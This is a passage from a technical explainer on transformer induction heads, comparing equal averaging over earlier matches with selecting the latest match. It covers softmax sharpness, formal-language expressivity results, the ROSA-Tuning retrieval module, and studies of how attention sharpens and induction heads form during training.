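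The model gets the grid as one long sequence of tokens and has to infer the rule. A match is an earlier cell with the same neighbourhood pattern as the cell the model has to predict, and the head averages the states of the matching cells. The neighbours can be far apart in the sequence, so the first layer has to gather them before the second layer can compare patterns.

Theorem 9 in the paper gives conditions under which this works with ordinary softmax. The match score counts how many of the k neighbours agree, so an exact match scores 1 higher than the nearest mismatch. If the first layer copies each neighbour with an error of up to ε, this gap can shrink to 1 − (2k + 2)ε, and exact matches can have unequal scores. Let Δ be β times the reduced gap, N the sequence length and m the number of matches.

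For a deterministic rule, the prediction is exactly right if ε < 1/(2k + 2) and

$$\Delta > \ln\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,(N-m)}{m}.$$

All the matches have the same next state, so it doesn't matter how the head divides the weight among them. The head only has to keep enough weight off the mismatches.

For a random rule, the matches can have different next states, and the estimate depends on their frequencies. If the head gives one match twice the weight of another, it counts that observation twice. The theorem therefore also limits how unequal the match scores can be. It includes the prior token and bounds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the Bayesian estimate, which is the extra prediction loss, in nats, from using the head's output instead. This divergence is at most κ, for any κ up to 1, if

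$$\Delta \ge \ln\frac{4N}{(m+V\alpha)\,\kappa} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac{\kappa}{16k\Delta},$$

where V is now the number of states. The condition on ε gets stricter as Δ grows, because a larger β magnifies the differences between near-ties.

The conditions are much stricter for a random rule than for a deterministic one. With two states, three neighbours, a sequence of 170 tokens, ten matches and α = 1, a deterministic rule is guaranteed to work if Δ is above 3.8 and ε is below 0.125. For a random rule with κ = 0.01, the guarantee requires Δ to be at least 8.6 and ε to be at most 0.000024, which is about 5,000 times smaller. These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a head may still work with larger errors. But a head that predicts repeated text perfectly could still be far from averaging its matches equally.

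Kazemian and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and tested them on rules absent from the training data. Some models had one first-layer head for each cell to gather, while others had a single first-layer head followed by a feed-forward network. In the table, accuracy is measured on deterministic rules, with the model building on its own earlier predictions. The KL divergence is measured on random rules and compares the model's predictions with smoothed counts.

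| Cells and rule | First layer | Accuracy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row, 2 states, 3 neighbours | One head | 99.99% | 0.0019 |
| Row, 2 states, 3 neighbours | Several heads | 100.00% | 0.0044 |
| Row, 3 states, 3 neighbours | One head | 100.00% | 0.0026 |
| Row, 3 states, 3 neighbours | Several heads | 100.00% | 0.0004 |
| Grid, 2 states, 5 neighbours | One head | 100.00% | 0.0013 |
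| Grid, 2 states, 5 neighbours | Several heads | 99.99% | 0.0038 |

The divergence stayed below 0.005 nats throughout, so the models came very close to Bayesian counting. To check whether they did this by matching, the researchers blocked second-layer attention to the matching cells. Accuracy fell in all three settings, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect. Blocking first-layer attention to the neighbours also lowered accuracy. A linear readout could recover the predicted probabilities from the model's internal state right after the second attention layer.

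The tests don't show whether trained models use anything like a prior token. Each test context contained every possible neighbourhood pattern, so the models never had to predict without a match. The trained models also had a feed-forward network after the second attention layer, which could have done the smoothing instead.

### From frequencies to logits

These calculations treat the head's output as a list of probabilities, but in a standard transformer it contributes to logits, which then go through a softmax. Suppose the output-value circuit multiplies the frequencies by 3 and nothing else affects the logits. In the running example, B, C and A then have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, compared with the original frequencies of 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

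No other multiplier gives the right answer either. To make B twice as likely as C, the multiplier has to be 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, but A then gets 1/7. A larger multiplier reduces A's share but makes B more than twice as likely as C. The problem is worse with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, because all the tokens that never followed A have a logit of 0. The multiplier then has to be about 16 for B to get half the probability, and at that value C gets only about 0.2%. Other parts of a real model can lower the logits of implausible tokens, so that a smaller multiplier is enough.

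Softmax returns the original frequencies only if the logits are their logarithms, up to an additive constant. The theoretical constructions mostly avoid the final softmax. Theorem 9 uses the attention output directly as a distribution. *What One Cannot, Two Can* replaces the final softmax with ReLU, which leaves the frequencies unchanged because they are never negative.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and suggest a linear approximation that replaces each frequency x with ax + b. The constant b cancels in the softmax, so only a matters. They report that this can get close to the optimal loss, and this is plausible for two or three tokens. With two tokens and a = 2.5, a frequency of 0.7 becomes a probability of 0.73, and 0.9 becomes 0.88.

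Gibson and colleagues point out that a linear readout is insufficient in principle, but that a feed-forward network after the second attention layer can compute the logarithms. They traced the connections in a trained model that counted successors and found that the second head's output passed through such a network before reaching the logits. The network also needs some form of smoothing, because a token with zero frequency would otherwise require a logit of minus infinity.

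## What changes if one match is chosen instead of averaging them all?

In the sequence A B A B A C A, an equal average over the matches favors B, which followed two of the three earlier As. Using only the latest match predicts C. Both rules start from the same match scores, and which one predicts better depends on the text.

Averaging all matches is better than choosing one when the token after A is random but its probabilities stay fixed, as in the Markov chains that Edelman and colleagues used. Every earlier match is an equally good sample of what follows A. Suppose B follows A two thirds of the time and C follows it the rest of the time. In a long text, a model that averages the matches and predicts the more frequent successor is right 67% of the time. A model that repeats the latest successor is right only when two independent draws agree, which happens (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time.

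Choosing the latest match gives the correct value when new values overwrite old ones. Suppose a program sets a variable to 0 nine times and then to 1. Averaging over the ten assignments gives the current value a weight of 10%, and 1 would outweigh 0 only after being assigned ten times.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) uses a small task of this kind. In the string a3b2b1a2c1a1c3, each letter is a name and the number after it is its new value. At each letter, the model has to give that letter's most recent earlier value, or a question mark if there is none. At the third a, the earlier values are 3 and 2, so the right answer is 2, but an equal average would give both values the same weight.

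Theoretical papers often define the task as copying the token that followed the latest match. Sanford and colleagues do this in their work on one-layer transformers, as do Yang and colleagues in their paper on simulating hard attention. A transformer can solve such a task perfectly without tracking how often each token followed a match.

### How softmax can pick one match

Softmax gives tied positions equal weights at every β, so picking one match requires a change to the scores. Lemma 8 in the paper by Yang and colleagues adds a small term that grows with the position j. Suppose the gap between matches and mismatches is at least 1. To favor the latest match, use

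$$\text{new score}_j = s_j + \frac{j}{2n}, \qquad \beta = 2\gamma n,$$

where n is the length of the text and γ sets how decisive the choice is. Subtracting j/(2n) instead favors the earliest match.

The added term is never more than 1/2, so it can't lift a mismatch above a match. Moving one position to the left lowers it by 1/(2n), and multiplying by β turns this into γ. Every other position therefore ends up at least γ below the latest match for each step of distance between them. Their weights shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, which leaves the latest match with at least

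$$\frac{1-e^{-\gamma}}{1+e^{-\gamma}}$$

of the total. For γ = 3 this is 90.5%. The head's output then differs from the value at the latest match by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest absolute value, or about 0.2 if the values lie between −1 and 1.

In the running example, n = 7 and the added term is j/14. The matches at positions 2, 4 and 6 score about 1.14, 1.29 and 1.43, and the highest mismatch, at position 7, scores 0.5. With γ = 3, β is 42.

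| β | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.0% | 36.4% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 57.2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 22.9% | 77.1% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 94.3% | almost 0 |
| 42 | 0.2% | 99.8% | almost 0 |

The result at β = 42 is much better than the guarantee because the matches are two positions apart and the mismatches score far lower than the lemma has to assume.

C overtakes B at a β of about 3.4. Between 3.4 and 42, the head computes a weighted average in which each match gets $e^{-\beta/7}$ times the weight of the next one. This can be better than either extreme when the frequencies in a text drift slowly, because the head still pools several observations but relies more on recent ones.

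In a long text, picking one match requires a much larger β than averaging them all. If the two latest matches are adjacent and the later one should get 99% of the weight, then with the term j/(2n), β must be about 9,200 at 1,000 tokens and 9.2 million at a million tokens. An equal average over four matches with 1% leakage requires a β of only 10.1 and 17.0 at those lengths. If the two latest matches are 100 positions apart, the β required to pick the later one is 100 times smaller, but it still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

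A steeper position term would allow a smaller β but limit how far back the head can attend. If the term rises by r per position, a mismatch more than 1/r positions after a match scores higher than the match. Jerad and colleagues suggest that position encodings that favor recent tokens, such as ALiBi, may work well partly because they help transformers approximate choosing the latest match. ALiBi has this trade-off because it lowers each score in proportion to distance.

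The term j/(2n) also depends on n, which isn't known in advance when a model generates text. For this case, Yang and colleagues subtract 1/j instead, which also favors later positions but depends only on j. Neighbouring positions late in a text then differ by only about 1/j², so the lemma uses a larger β, equal to γn². With γ = 3 and 1,000 tokens, β is 3 million instead of 6,000.

Adding a term that grows with position also turns average-hard attention into unique-hard attention. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) adds j/(2n) to the score at each position j of an average-hard head. The rightmost match then scores at least 1, every mismatch scores less than 1/2, and no ties remain to be averaged. If nothing matches, an extra default position receives the attention weight.

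### What each kind of attention can compute

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* proves the claim in its title for transformers with unique-hard attention, no position embeddings, and a mask that keeps each position from attending to itself. A language here is a set of strings, and a transformer recognises it by accepting exactly those strings. Star-free languages are those we can define from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without the "star" operation that repeats a pattern any number of times.

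Some repeating patterns are still star-free. For example, the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on are the non-empty strings that don't start with b, don't end with a, and never contain aa or bb. The set of strings made up only of an even number of a's is not star-free, because recognising it requires counting modulo 2.

The proof uses B-RASP, a small programming language in which every value is true or false. An attention step in B-RASP selects the leftmost or rightmost position that passes a test and reads its value, or returns a default if no position passes. Yang and colleagues show how to translate any B-RASP program into a unique-hard transformer and back. The translation back works because each head copies a single vector instead of mixing many, so a given transformer can produce only finitely many vectors, however long the text is. Such a transformer can check whether C has followed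 A at least twice, but it cannot store a count that grows without limit.

For these languages, attending to the rightmost match among earlier positions is enough, and adding leftmost attention makes no difference. But for every depth, there is a language that requires one more layer.

RASP, the language that Tracr compiles and on which B-RASP is based, averages over the selected positions instead, in a step called "aggregate".

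Averaging lets a head compare counts. The standard example is MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has more 1s than 0s. An average-hard head can give every position the same score and read +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0. The average is positive exactly when there are more 1s. The same method can test whether B has followed A more often than C has. With +1 for B and −1 for C, the average in the running example is 1/3, so B has followed A more often. The unique-hard transformers described above can't recognise MAJORITY, because all star-free languages are regular and MAJORITY is not.

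Comparing counts is also enough for PARITY, deciding whether the number of 1s is odd. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the number is odd exactly when no position has as many 1s before it as from that position onward. In 1 0 1, the middle position has one 1 before it and one from there onward, so the number of 1s is even. Unique-hard attention can't decide PARITY, even with the original transformer's sinusoidal position embeddings (if their frequencies are rational numbers).

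Averaging is not always more powerful than choosing one match. Jerad and colleagues point out that with a fixed number of bits per value and no position encodings, soft attention, average-hard attention and leftmost unique-hard attention can all compute the same things, and the rightmost version can compute more. Constructions that compare counts need more precision as texts get longer, because one extra 1 among n tokens changes the average by only about 1/n. With fixed precision, rounding eventually removes that difference.

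Rightmost attention keeps its advantage because it can use order. If every earlier position has the same score, it picks the previous token, while leftmost attention picks the first token of the text. Leftmost attention could find the previous token only if that token alone had the top score among earlier positions, and no score can meet this condition for every reading position.

Rightmost attention can also imitate leftmost attention in two steps. First, it determines at each position whether there is an earlier match. Second, it selects the only match without an earlier one, which is the leftmost. In the running example, positions 4 and 6 have earlier matches and position 2 doesn't, so the second step selects position 2.

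This difference matters for overwritten values. In the flip-flop task, a text contains instructions to write or ignore a symbol, and after each "read" instruction the model must repeat the symbol from the latest "write". Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers struggle with this, and Jerad and colleagues suggest that this is because soft attention can't locate the latest write. They prove that leftmost attention is equivalent to a kind of automaton that can never return to a state it has left, but a memory that changes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 must return to an earlier state.

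The explanation is plausible, but it comes from models without position encodings, which most trained transformers have. With a suitable position term and a large enough β, soft attention can find the latest write (Lemma 8). The difficulty in practice may therefore be learning precise enough scores, especially for texts longer than those in training.

PARITY also shows that trained models may not learn everything they could compute in principle. Transformers with soft attention can recognise it, but in practice they fail to learn it. Yang and colleagues suggest that unique-hard attention, which can't compute PARITY at all, may therefore be more realistic than it looks.

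### Why one changed token has so little effect

A result Hahn proved in 2020 explains why picking one match needs such a large β. In a transformer that uses ordinary softmax, changing one input token changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n. This bound holds if the transformer keeps the same parameters for every text length, its position embeddings have bounded size, and its other operations are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that they can magnify a difference only by a bounded factor.

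This follows from the earlier bound of $e^D/n$ on every attention weight, where D is the spread of the scores after multiplication by β. In the first layer, changing one token therefore changes a head's output at other positions by at most a constant times 1/n. In the next layer, the changed position again has little weight and the other positions have changed only slightly, so the head's average also changes only slightly. Each further layer increases the constant but keeps the factor 1/n.

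Choosing the latest match requires much greater sensitivity to a single token than averaging all the matches. If the last assignment in a program changes from 0 to 1, so does the right answer, however long the program is. An equal average over m matches changes by only 1/m when one successor changes. A change of that size is compatible with Hahn's lemma if the matches make up a fixed share of the text, but not if there are always only one or two.

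The lemma doesn't rule out such tasks, because an output can cross a decision threshold by a tiny amount. Chiang and Cholak built a soft-attention transformer that solves PARITY this way, with a margin that shrinks as the text gets longer. But a later part of a network that needs a clear 0 or 1 can't use such an output directly.

The constant $e^D$ also matters for texts of ordinary length. It is about 2.6 million for the sharpest head that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B, so the limit doesn't restrict that head's weights until a text is longer than that many tokens.

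Yang and colleagues list four ways around the lemma, each of which gives up one of its assumptions:

- **Temperature scaling:** β grows with the length of the text, as in Lemma 8.
- **Rounding:** the network rounds approximate values back to exact ones. Sanford and colleagues did this in other work, but rounding to about log n bits requires a feed-forward network that gets larger as n grows.
- **Layer normalisation:** this common operation divides a vector by its standard deviation, so in its original form it can magnify tiny differences without limit. Practical versions usually add a small constant to the denominator, which restores a limit.
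- **Unbounded position embeddings:** if the embeddings grow with position, so can the scores.

According to Yang and colleagues, β should have to grow about as fast as n when temperature scaling must produce a fixed difference between accepting and rejecting a string. Lemma 8 achieves this rate when the model knows n. With γ = 3, the error is below 1/4, and a small feed-forward network can turn values below 1/4 into 0 and values above 3/4 into 1. This keeps errors from building up across layers, so soft attention can simulate every masked unique-hard transformer.

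Average-hard attention is harder to imitate because an average can take many values, and the network can't round 0.6 without knowing whether it should have been 2/3. Theorem 26 in the same paper shows that soft attention can still come close. Take an average-hard transformer whose gap is at least g(n) on texts of length n, and replace its attention with softmax at an inverse temperature that grows at the rate

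$$\frac{1}{g(n)}\,\ln\frac{n\,x_{\max}(n)}{g(n)},$$

where $x_{\max}(n)$ is the largest entry in the input embeddings, or 1 if that is larger. With a suitable constant factor, the outputs agree to within any tolerance that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. The constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

For a yes-or-no match test with a gap of 1 and bounded embeddings, the theorem requires β to grow like ln n, the same rate as the leakage bound for a single head. If a position term breaks the ties, the gap shrinks to about 1/n and the theorem requires β to grow like n ln n. Lemma 8 avoids the extra logarithm because its scores keep falling with distance, while the general theorem also covers the case where all the competing scores are only the minimum gap below the top score.

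### Exact matching as a separate module

*ROSA-Tuning* moves the search for matches out of attention. It adds a string-matching module that can search the entire text to a model whose attention can read only the most recent 2,048 tokens. The paper uses the equal-average limit to justify the design, but the module returns one match instead of an average.

In each layer, the module converts each vector component into a bit, according to whether it is positive, and groups the bits in fours. Each group, called a route, produces its own stream of symbols from an alphabet of 16. A layer with 2,048 components has 512 routes. For each route, a data structure called a suffix automaton finds the longest recent stretch of the query stream that has occurred before in the key stream. The module takes the most recent occurrence and reads the value just after it. If there is no match, the module adds nothing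 to the residual stream, so it doesn't need an attention sink.

The module selects the longest match and, among matches of equal length, the most recent. If we treat tokens as symbols, the text D A B A C D A ends in D A, which occurred once before and was followed by B. The module therefore returns B, even though the most recent earlier A was followed by C. In the running example, the longest match is a single A, which occurred three times before. The module returns only C, the token that followed the latest of those three.

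An appendix to the paper argues that the result about equal averages carries over to many routes. In this argument, each route has its own set of matches, and the model combines what the routes read. However, the argument lets each route perform either "uniform aggregation or successor read-out", and the two differ whenever the matches have different successors. In the running example, if all the routes have the same pattern of repeats, they all return C, however many there are.

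Different routes could find different matches, because each converts the text into different symbols. But each route supplies only four components of the value. If one route reads B and another reads C, some components come from B and others from C, whereas an average mixes B and C two to one in every component. A learned output matrix could combine the routes into something like an average, but it would need about twice as many routes reading B as C, or suitable weights for them, to recover the right frequencies. Nothing in the retrieval rule produces either condition.

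The module also merges runs of identical symbols before searching. This changes the counts, although according to the paper it doesn't affect the argument. In A A B A, the earlier As are followed by A and B, so an equal average gives A and B half the weight each. After merging, the text is A B A, and the earlier A is followed only by B.

The argument is more convincing for long matches. In a random stream of 32,768 symbols from an alphabet of 16, the longest match would typically be three or four symbols long, and few positions would share it. If only one position has the longest match, choosing the latest match and averaging over the longest matches give the same result. So the module is best understood as a way to find a relevant passage, and the equal-average theorem adds little support for it.

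Choosing one position also makes training harder. A small change to a query usually doesn't change which match is chosen, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For each bit of the query, the researchers instead compute what the module would have read if that bit had been 0 and if it had been 1, and use the difference as the gradient.

They tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba:

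| Task | Full attention | Windowed attention | Windowed attention with module |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 42.0 | 32.5 | 40.5 |
| TriviaQA | 86.2 | 61.6 | 84.3 |
| MultiNews | 23.2 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| TREC | 72.7 | 52.7 | 68.0 |
| GovReport | 31.1 | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| Finding a fact in 32,000 tokens | 100.0 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| Average | 59.2 | 29.4 | 57.1 |

The paper presents these as results on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. The last task has a large effect on the average. Without it, the averages are 51.1 for full attention, 34.1 for windowed attention and 48.6 with the module, still a large improvement over windowed attention. On six general benchmarks not focused on long texts, the model with the module averaged 70.5%, against 71.0% for full attention.

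Some of the improvement may come from extra training. The model with the module was trained on about 37 billion additional tokens, while the windowed model was the released version. A windowed model with the same additional training would have been a fairer comparison. It probably wouldn't have found the hidden fact every time, but it might have narrowed the gap on the other tasks.

The module fell furthest below full attention on GovReport, a test of summarising long reports, and TREC, a test of classifying questions from labelled examples. Both require information from many parts of the text, so reading one match per route could be a disadvantage. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because the module did slightly better than full attention on MultiNews, which is also a summarising test.

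The researchers also tested small models on MQAR, a task in which the model reads a text that pairs many keys with values and later has to recall the values. The texts were 512 tokens long, and windowed attention covered only 32 tokens. After four rounds of training, accuracy was 99.6% with the module, 2.2% with windowed attention alone and 1.8% with full attention. After seven rounds, full attention reached 61.2% and was still improving, so the result mainly shows that a model learns the task faster with a built-in matcher. The test can't show whether choosing one match is better than averaging, because each key has only one value and both rules give the same answer.

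The paper's other experiments don't compare the two rules either. They vary the number of bits per symbol and the point at which the module's output enters the layer, and both changes have very small effects. A direct test would keep the same matches but replace the latest successor with the average of all their successors.

### Counting over all the matches

Other designs keep exact matching but use every match. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) defines a "generalized induction head" that compares selected tokens from the recent history with the corresponding tokens before each earlier position. It combines the tokens from all the positions where these match. If the selected history is just the previous token, this is a statistical induction head. The selected tokens don't have to be next to each other, so the head can skip positions that don't affect what comes next.

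A head that scores positions by how many recent tokens agree, like the one described earlier, finds the longest match and also counts successors. In D A B A C D A it gives B, as *ROSA-Tuning* does. In A B A B A C A, *ROSA-Tuning* returns C, but the head averages over the three tied matches. Long matches usually occur only a few times, so the successor frequencies are less reliable, but they still show when the successors disagree.

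Models can benefit from built-in matching even though they can learn it themselves. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) added heads that match sequences of several tokens to language models with about 340 million parameters. The transformer's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell by 6.7%. The paper concludes that models of this size don't learn this kind of matching well enough from ordinary text.

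Exact matches of long sequences are rare, so counting only those gives most possible next tokens zero probability. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that an induction head can avoid this if its attention is not completely hard. Partial matches then keep some weight, so the head combines evidence from longer and shorter contexts, as older statistical language models did.

Suppose a head scores each position by how many of the two tokens before it match the last two tokens of the sequence. In D A B A C D A, B scores 2, C scores 1, and the other five positions score 0. At β = 2, B gets 82% of the weight and C gets 11%. At β = 5, B gets over 99%. A large β makes the average over exact matches accurate but leaves almost no weight on shorter matches, so a head that uses both needs a moderate β.

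Trained models in the same study used this kind of partial matching when their texts had no special starting token. With a starting token, they behaved as if they added a fixed number of imaginary observations to each count, as the prior token does in the earlier construction. When the probabilities after long contexts resembled those after shorter ones, the models combined both methods.

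## Does training push attention towards the hard limit?

In a trained transformer, β reflects the size of the query and key weights, so attention gets sharper as training enlarges them. A short calculation shows why it might. Suppose the head's output is the model's prediction, every match is followed by the correct next token, and no mismatch supplies that token. The probability of the correct token is then p, the total weight on the matches, and the loss is −ln p. With the earlier formula for p,

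$$-\frac{d(-\ln p)}{d\beta} = 1-p.$$

Gradient descent therefore raises β at a rate proportional to the leakage. The leakage never reaches zero, so β keeps growing, but more and more slowly. At large β the leakage is proportional to $e^{-\beta}$, so β grows like the logarithm of the number of training steps.

This calculation assumes that the matches always give the right answer and that their scores tie exactly. Both assumptions often fail for ordinary text and trained heads.

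### Weight growth and saturated attention

In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters. The norm of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew in proportion to √t, where t is the number of training steps. They proved that if all the weights grow by the same factor while their direction settles, the network approaches a "saturated" version of itself, in which attention is average-hard. If the query and key matrices both grow in proportion to √t, β grows in proportion to t.

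The growth is weak evidence that training favors hard attention. If each update is perpendicular to the current weights and has a constant length, the squared norm grows in proportion to t by Pythagoras' theorem, so the norm grows like √t. T5's updates were nearly perpendicular to its weights for most of training. But a random walk in many dimensions also moves away from its starting point like √t. Successive T5 checkpoints pointed in increasingly similar directions, but successive positions in a random walk would too, because each step gets smaller relative to the distance already covered.

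A better test is to multiply all of a model's weights by 1,000 and see how much its internal vectors change. In the last layer of T5 and XLNet, another language model, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was at least 0.9. For RoBERTa it was 0.65, and for most untrained models it was close to 0. Small language models that Merrill and colleagues trained themselves reached 1.00.

In these small models, most heads with enlarged weights attended either to about one position or to all the available positions, about 41 on average. Few heads fell in between, as a head that averages over three matches would. However, enlarging the weights multiplies β by at least a million, so a head that averages over nearly tied matches at its trained weights would look in this test like a head that picks one.

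### How training can favor a single position

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) explains why attention can concentrate on one position even when spreading it out would work equally well. In the paper's simplified model, training adjusts a separate score and value vector for each position. A position's score rises if its value is more useful than the current weighted average of the values, and its value improves at a rate proportional to its weight. A position with a small lead therefore gets more weight, so its value improves faster and its lead grows.

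For the logistic loss, which is standard for yes-or-no classification, they prove that the weight of the position with the most useful initial value tends to 1. The bound on the other weights shrinks only like 1/ln t, so convergence may be slow. With squared error, the gradient fades sooner and the concentration generally stops partway. The effect is also weaker when the model must match a probability distribution, a task closer to predicting random successors.

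One experiment tested the idea on sequences in which every token reveals the right class, so an equal average would classify them perfectly. A transformer with one layer and one softmax head relied on so few tokens that changing a single one could easily reverse its prediction. The effect gradually disappeared with more heads and layers.

In a real attention head, all positions share the same query, key and value matrices. If the three matches in A B A B A C A have identical keys, they get the same score whatever the weights are, so training can't separate them, but it can separate matches whose keys differ consistently, for example by position. The result gives reason to doubt that training preserves near-ties, but it doesn't apply to exact ties.

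### A task that requires matching

To study how matching develops, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task with random vectors instead of words. Each sample starts with T independent Gaussian vectors. The researchers pick one at random, excluding the last, and generate a query correlated only with it. The model has to output the vector right after the chosen one, transformed by a fixed matrix and with a little noise added.

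The model has no obvious shortcut for finding the match, so it must compare the query with the earlier vectors. It can't memorise which vector follows which, because every sample has new vectors and each successor is independent of the vector before it. Nothing marks the chosen vector in advance, because its position is random and both it and the query have the same distribution as the other vectors.

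Most experiments used 8 or 16 vectors with 16 or 32 components, and two-layer transformers built like GPT-2 or Llama 3. The loss stayed on a plateau, dropped sharply and levelled off near the minimum set by the noise. The previous-token and induction scores stayed near their random starting values during the plateau and rose close to 1 as the loss dropped. In one run, all heads had negligible scores at step 120. By step 200, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token and heads in the second layer attended to the token after the match. One-layer models never solved the task, while models with 2 to 32 layers all developed the circuit.

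The circuit also worked on other data. Gonon and colleagues froze all of a trained model except its input and output layers, then retrained those layers on handwritten characters. The model sees two labelled characters and has to give the label of a third, which is a copy of one of them. The partly frozen model reached 90% accuracy with a third of the computation that a model trained from scratch needed. It eventually reached 99%, which the model trained from scratch didn't.

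They then compared transformers with sequence models that don't use attention, keeping size and computation per prediction similar. They used an easy version of the task, with eight vectors of 16 components.

| Model | Training steps | Squared error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers (GPT-2 and Llama 3 designs) | 2,000 | about 0.01, the noise level |
| S4 | 20,000 | about 0.05 |
| H3 and Hyena | 20,000 | above 0.1 |
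| GRU | 20,000 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

A model that always answered zero would have an error of about 1, so the other models learned part of the task. The difficult part seems to be comparing a query with everything stored. Memory size is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the context is only 128 numbers and each layer of the GRU, a recurrent network, has 208 components. These results don't cover newer designs such as Mamba, so they don't show that only attention can do this task.

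### Why the weights grow without limit

Gonon and colleagues also prove a theorem about the second half of the circuit. They simplify the task so that the query is an exact copy of the chosen vector and the target is an exact copy of its successor. They build in a perfect previous-token head, fix the values, and train only the matrix $W$, the product of the query and key matrices. For a query $e$, the match score for the successor of $e_t$ is $e_t^\top W e$.

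The match's margin over another position is the match's score minus that position's score. The correct successor gets weight a = 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of $e^{-\text{margin}}$ over all the other positions.

The first step of the proof shows that the margins have to grow forever if the error is to vanish. The output is a times the target plus (1 − a) times some average u of the other candidates, so its distance from the target is

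$$(1-a)\,\lVert u - \text{target}\rVert.$$

If no average of the other candidates equals the target, the second factor can't get arbitrarily small. The error then goes to zero only if a tends to 1, which requires the softmax margins to grow without bound. Without this condition, the head could reproduce the target by mixing several wrong vectors, and W could stay finite. For random Gaussian vectors with at least T − 1 components, the condition holds with probability 1.

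Many matrices give the match the highest score in every training sample, and multiplying any of them by a growing constant drives the error to zero, so low error alone does not determine the direction in which W grows. Late in training, each gradient step is a sum of terms that each raise one margin, and the size of a term is roughly proportional to $e^{-\text{margin}}S$. The terms for the smallest margins are therefore the largest. W approaches the direction of the max-margin separator, the matrix that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given norm. A support vector machine, a classical method for separating two classes, solves the same kind of problem.

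With squared error, giving more weight to a wrong vector early in training can reduce the error if it moves the average closer to the target, so some terms can lower a margin. The proof rules this out late in training by requiring that the differences between the wrong candidates and the target all have positive inner products with each other. Random vectors are very likely to meet this condition when the dimension is large compared with ln(nT), where n is the number of training samples.

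The growth rate follows from the size of the gradient. Suppose the smallest margins are all about f. The leakage is then proportional to $e^{-f}$, and so is the error in the output. The effect of a small change in W on the output is also proportional to $e^{-f}$, which makes the gradient of the squared error proportional to $e^{-2f}$. With τ for the number of steps,

$$\frac{df}{d\tau} = c\,e^{-2f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \tfrac12 \ln\tau + \text{constant}.$$

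With cross-entropy on the position of the match, the gradient is proportional to $e^{-f}$ and the margin grows like ln τ, twice as fast.

Sharpening is slow in both cases. In the earlier example with four matches, a text of a million tokens required a β about 6.9 higher than a text of 1,000 tokens. Raising the margin by that much would take about a million times as many training steps at the theorem's rate, and about a thousand times as many with cross-entropy.

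### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only to successful training runs, in which the error goes to zero and the squared gradients have a finite sum. It also assumes that the runs stabilize in particular ways, such as the closest competitors coming to account for nearly all the leakage. The researchers checked these conditions in one run of 40,000 steps on eight samples of four vectors, and the norm of W grew at the predicted rate. In other runs, the cosine similarity between W and the max-margin separator generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95. They couldn't tell whether W was converging slowly to the separator or heading in a different direction.

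For equal averaging, the theorem's biggest omission is the case of multiple matches, since every sample has exactly one. The margin compares that match with a wrong answer, and the proof does not establish how a head would divide its weight between two right answers. "Hard" selection in this theorem could therefore be either average-hard or unique-hard.

If several matches are nearly tied, one of them would eventually get all the weight as W grows, unless training also changed the direction of W. Changing the direction would reduce the loss only if the matches have different successors and the next token follows the frequencies of those successors.

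### When induction heads form

Real text is much less regular than these tasks, and a model trained on it may not form induction heads at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text with different batch and context sizes. The heads appeared after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

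updates, where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is their length in tokens. With 1,024-token sequences, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs fewer updates but almost nine times as many tokens. The number of parameters had no significant effect, and the formula also fitted existing models with up to 7 billion.

No induction heads formed when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. Short contexts contain few repeated pairs of tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues varied repetition directly. They generated text from the statistics of real token pairs and controlled two quantities. The first, frequency, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token. The second, reliability, is the probability that a repeated token is followed by the same token as before.

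Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. With a frequency of 10%, induction heads formed at a reliability of 30% or more but not at 10% or 20%. With a reliability of 10%, they never formed, even when 90% of tokens were repeats. A frequency of 10% with a reliability of 90% produces exactly as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 90% with a reliability of 10%, but induction heads formed only in the first case.

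Induction heads form most easily on data where the tokens that follow earlier matches tend to agree. On such data, the loss is nearly the same however a head divides its weight among the matches, so training may do little to push the head towards equal averaging.

Repetition alone wasn't enough. When each token was statistically independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats, no head got a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. Other measures showed partial copying in some of these models. Near the boundary, a skewed distribution of token frequencies and groups of similar tokens helped heads form. With frequency at 10% and reliability at 30%, heads formed only in the data that had both the skew and the groups.

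### Strong heads that do little work

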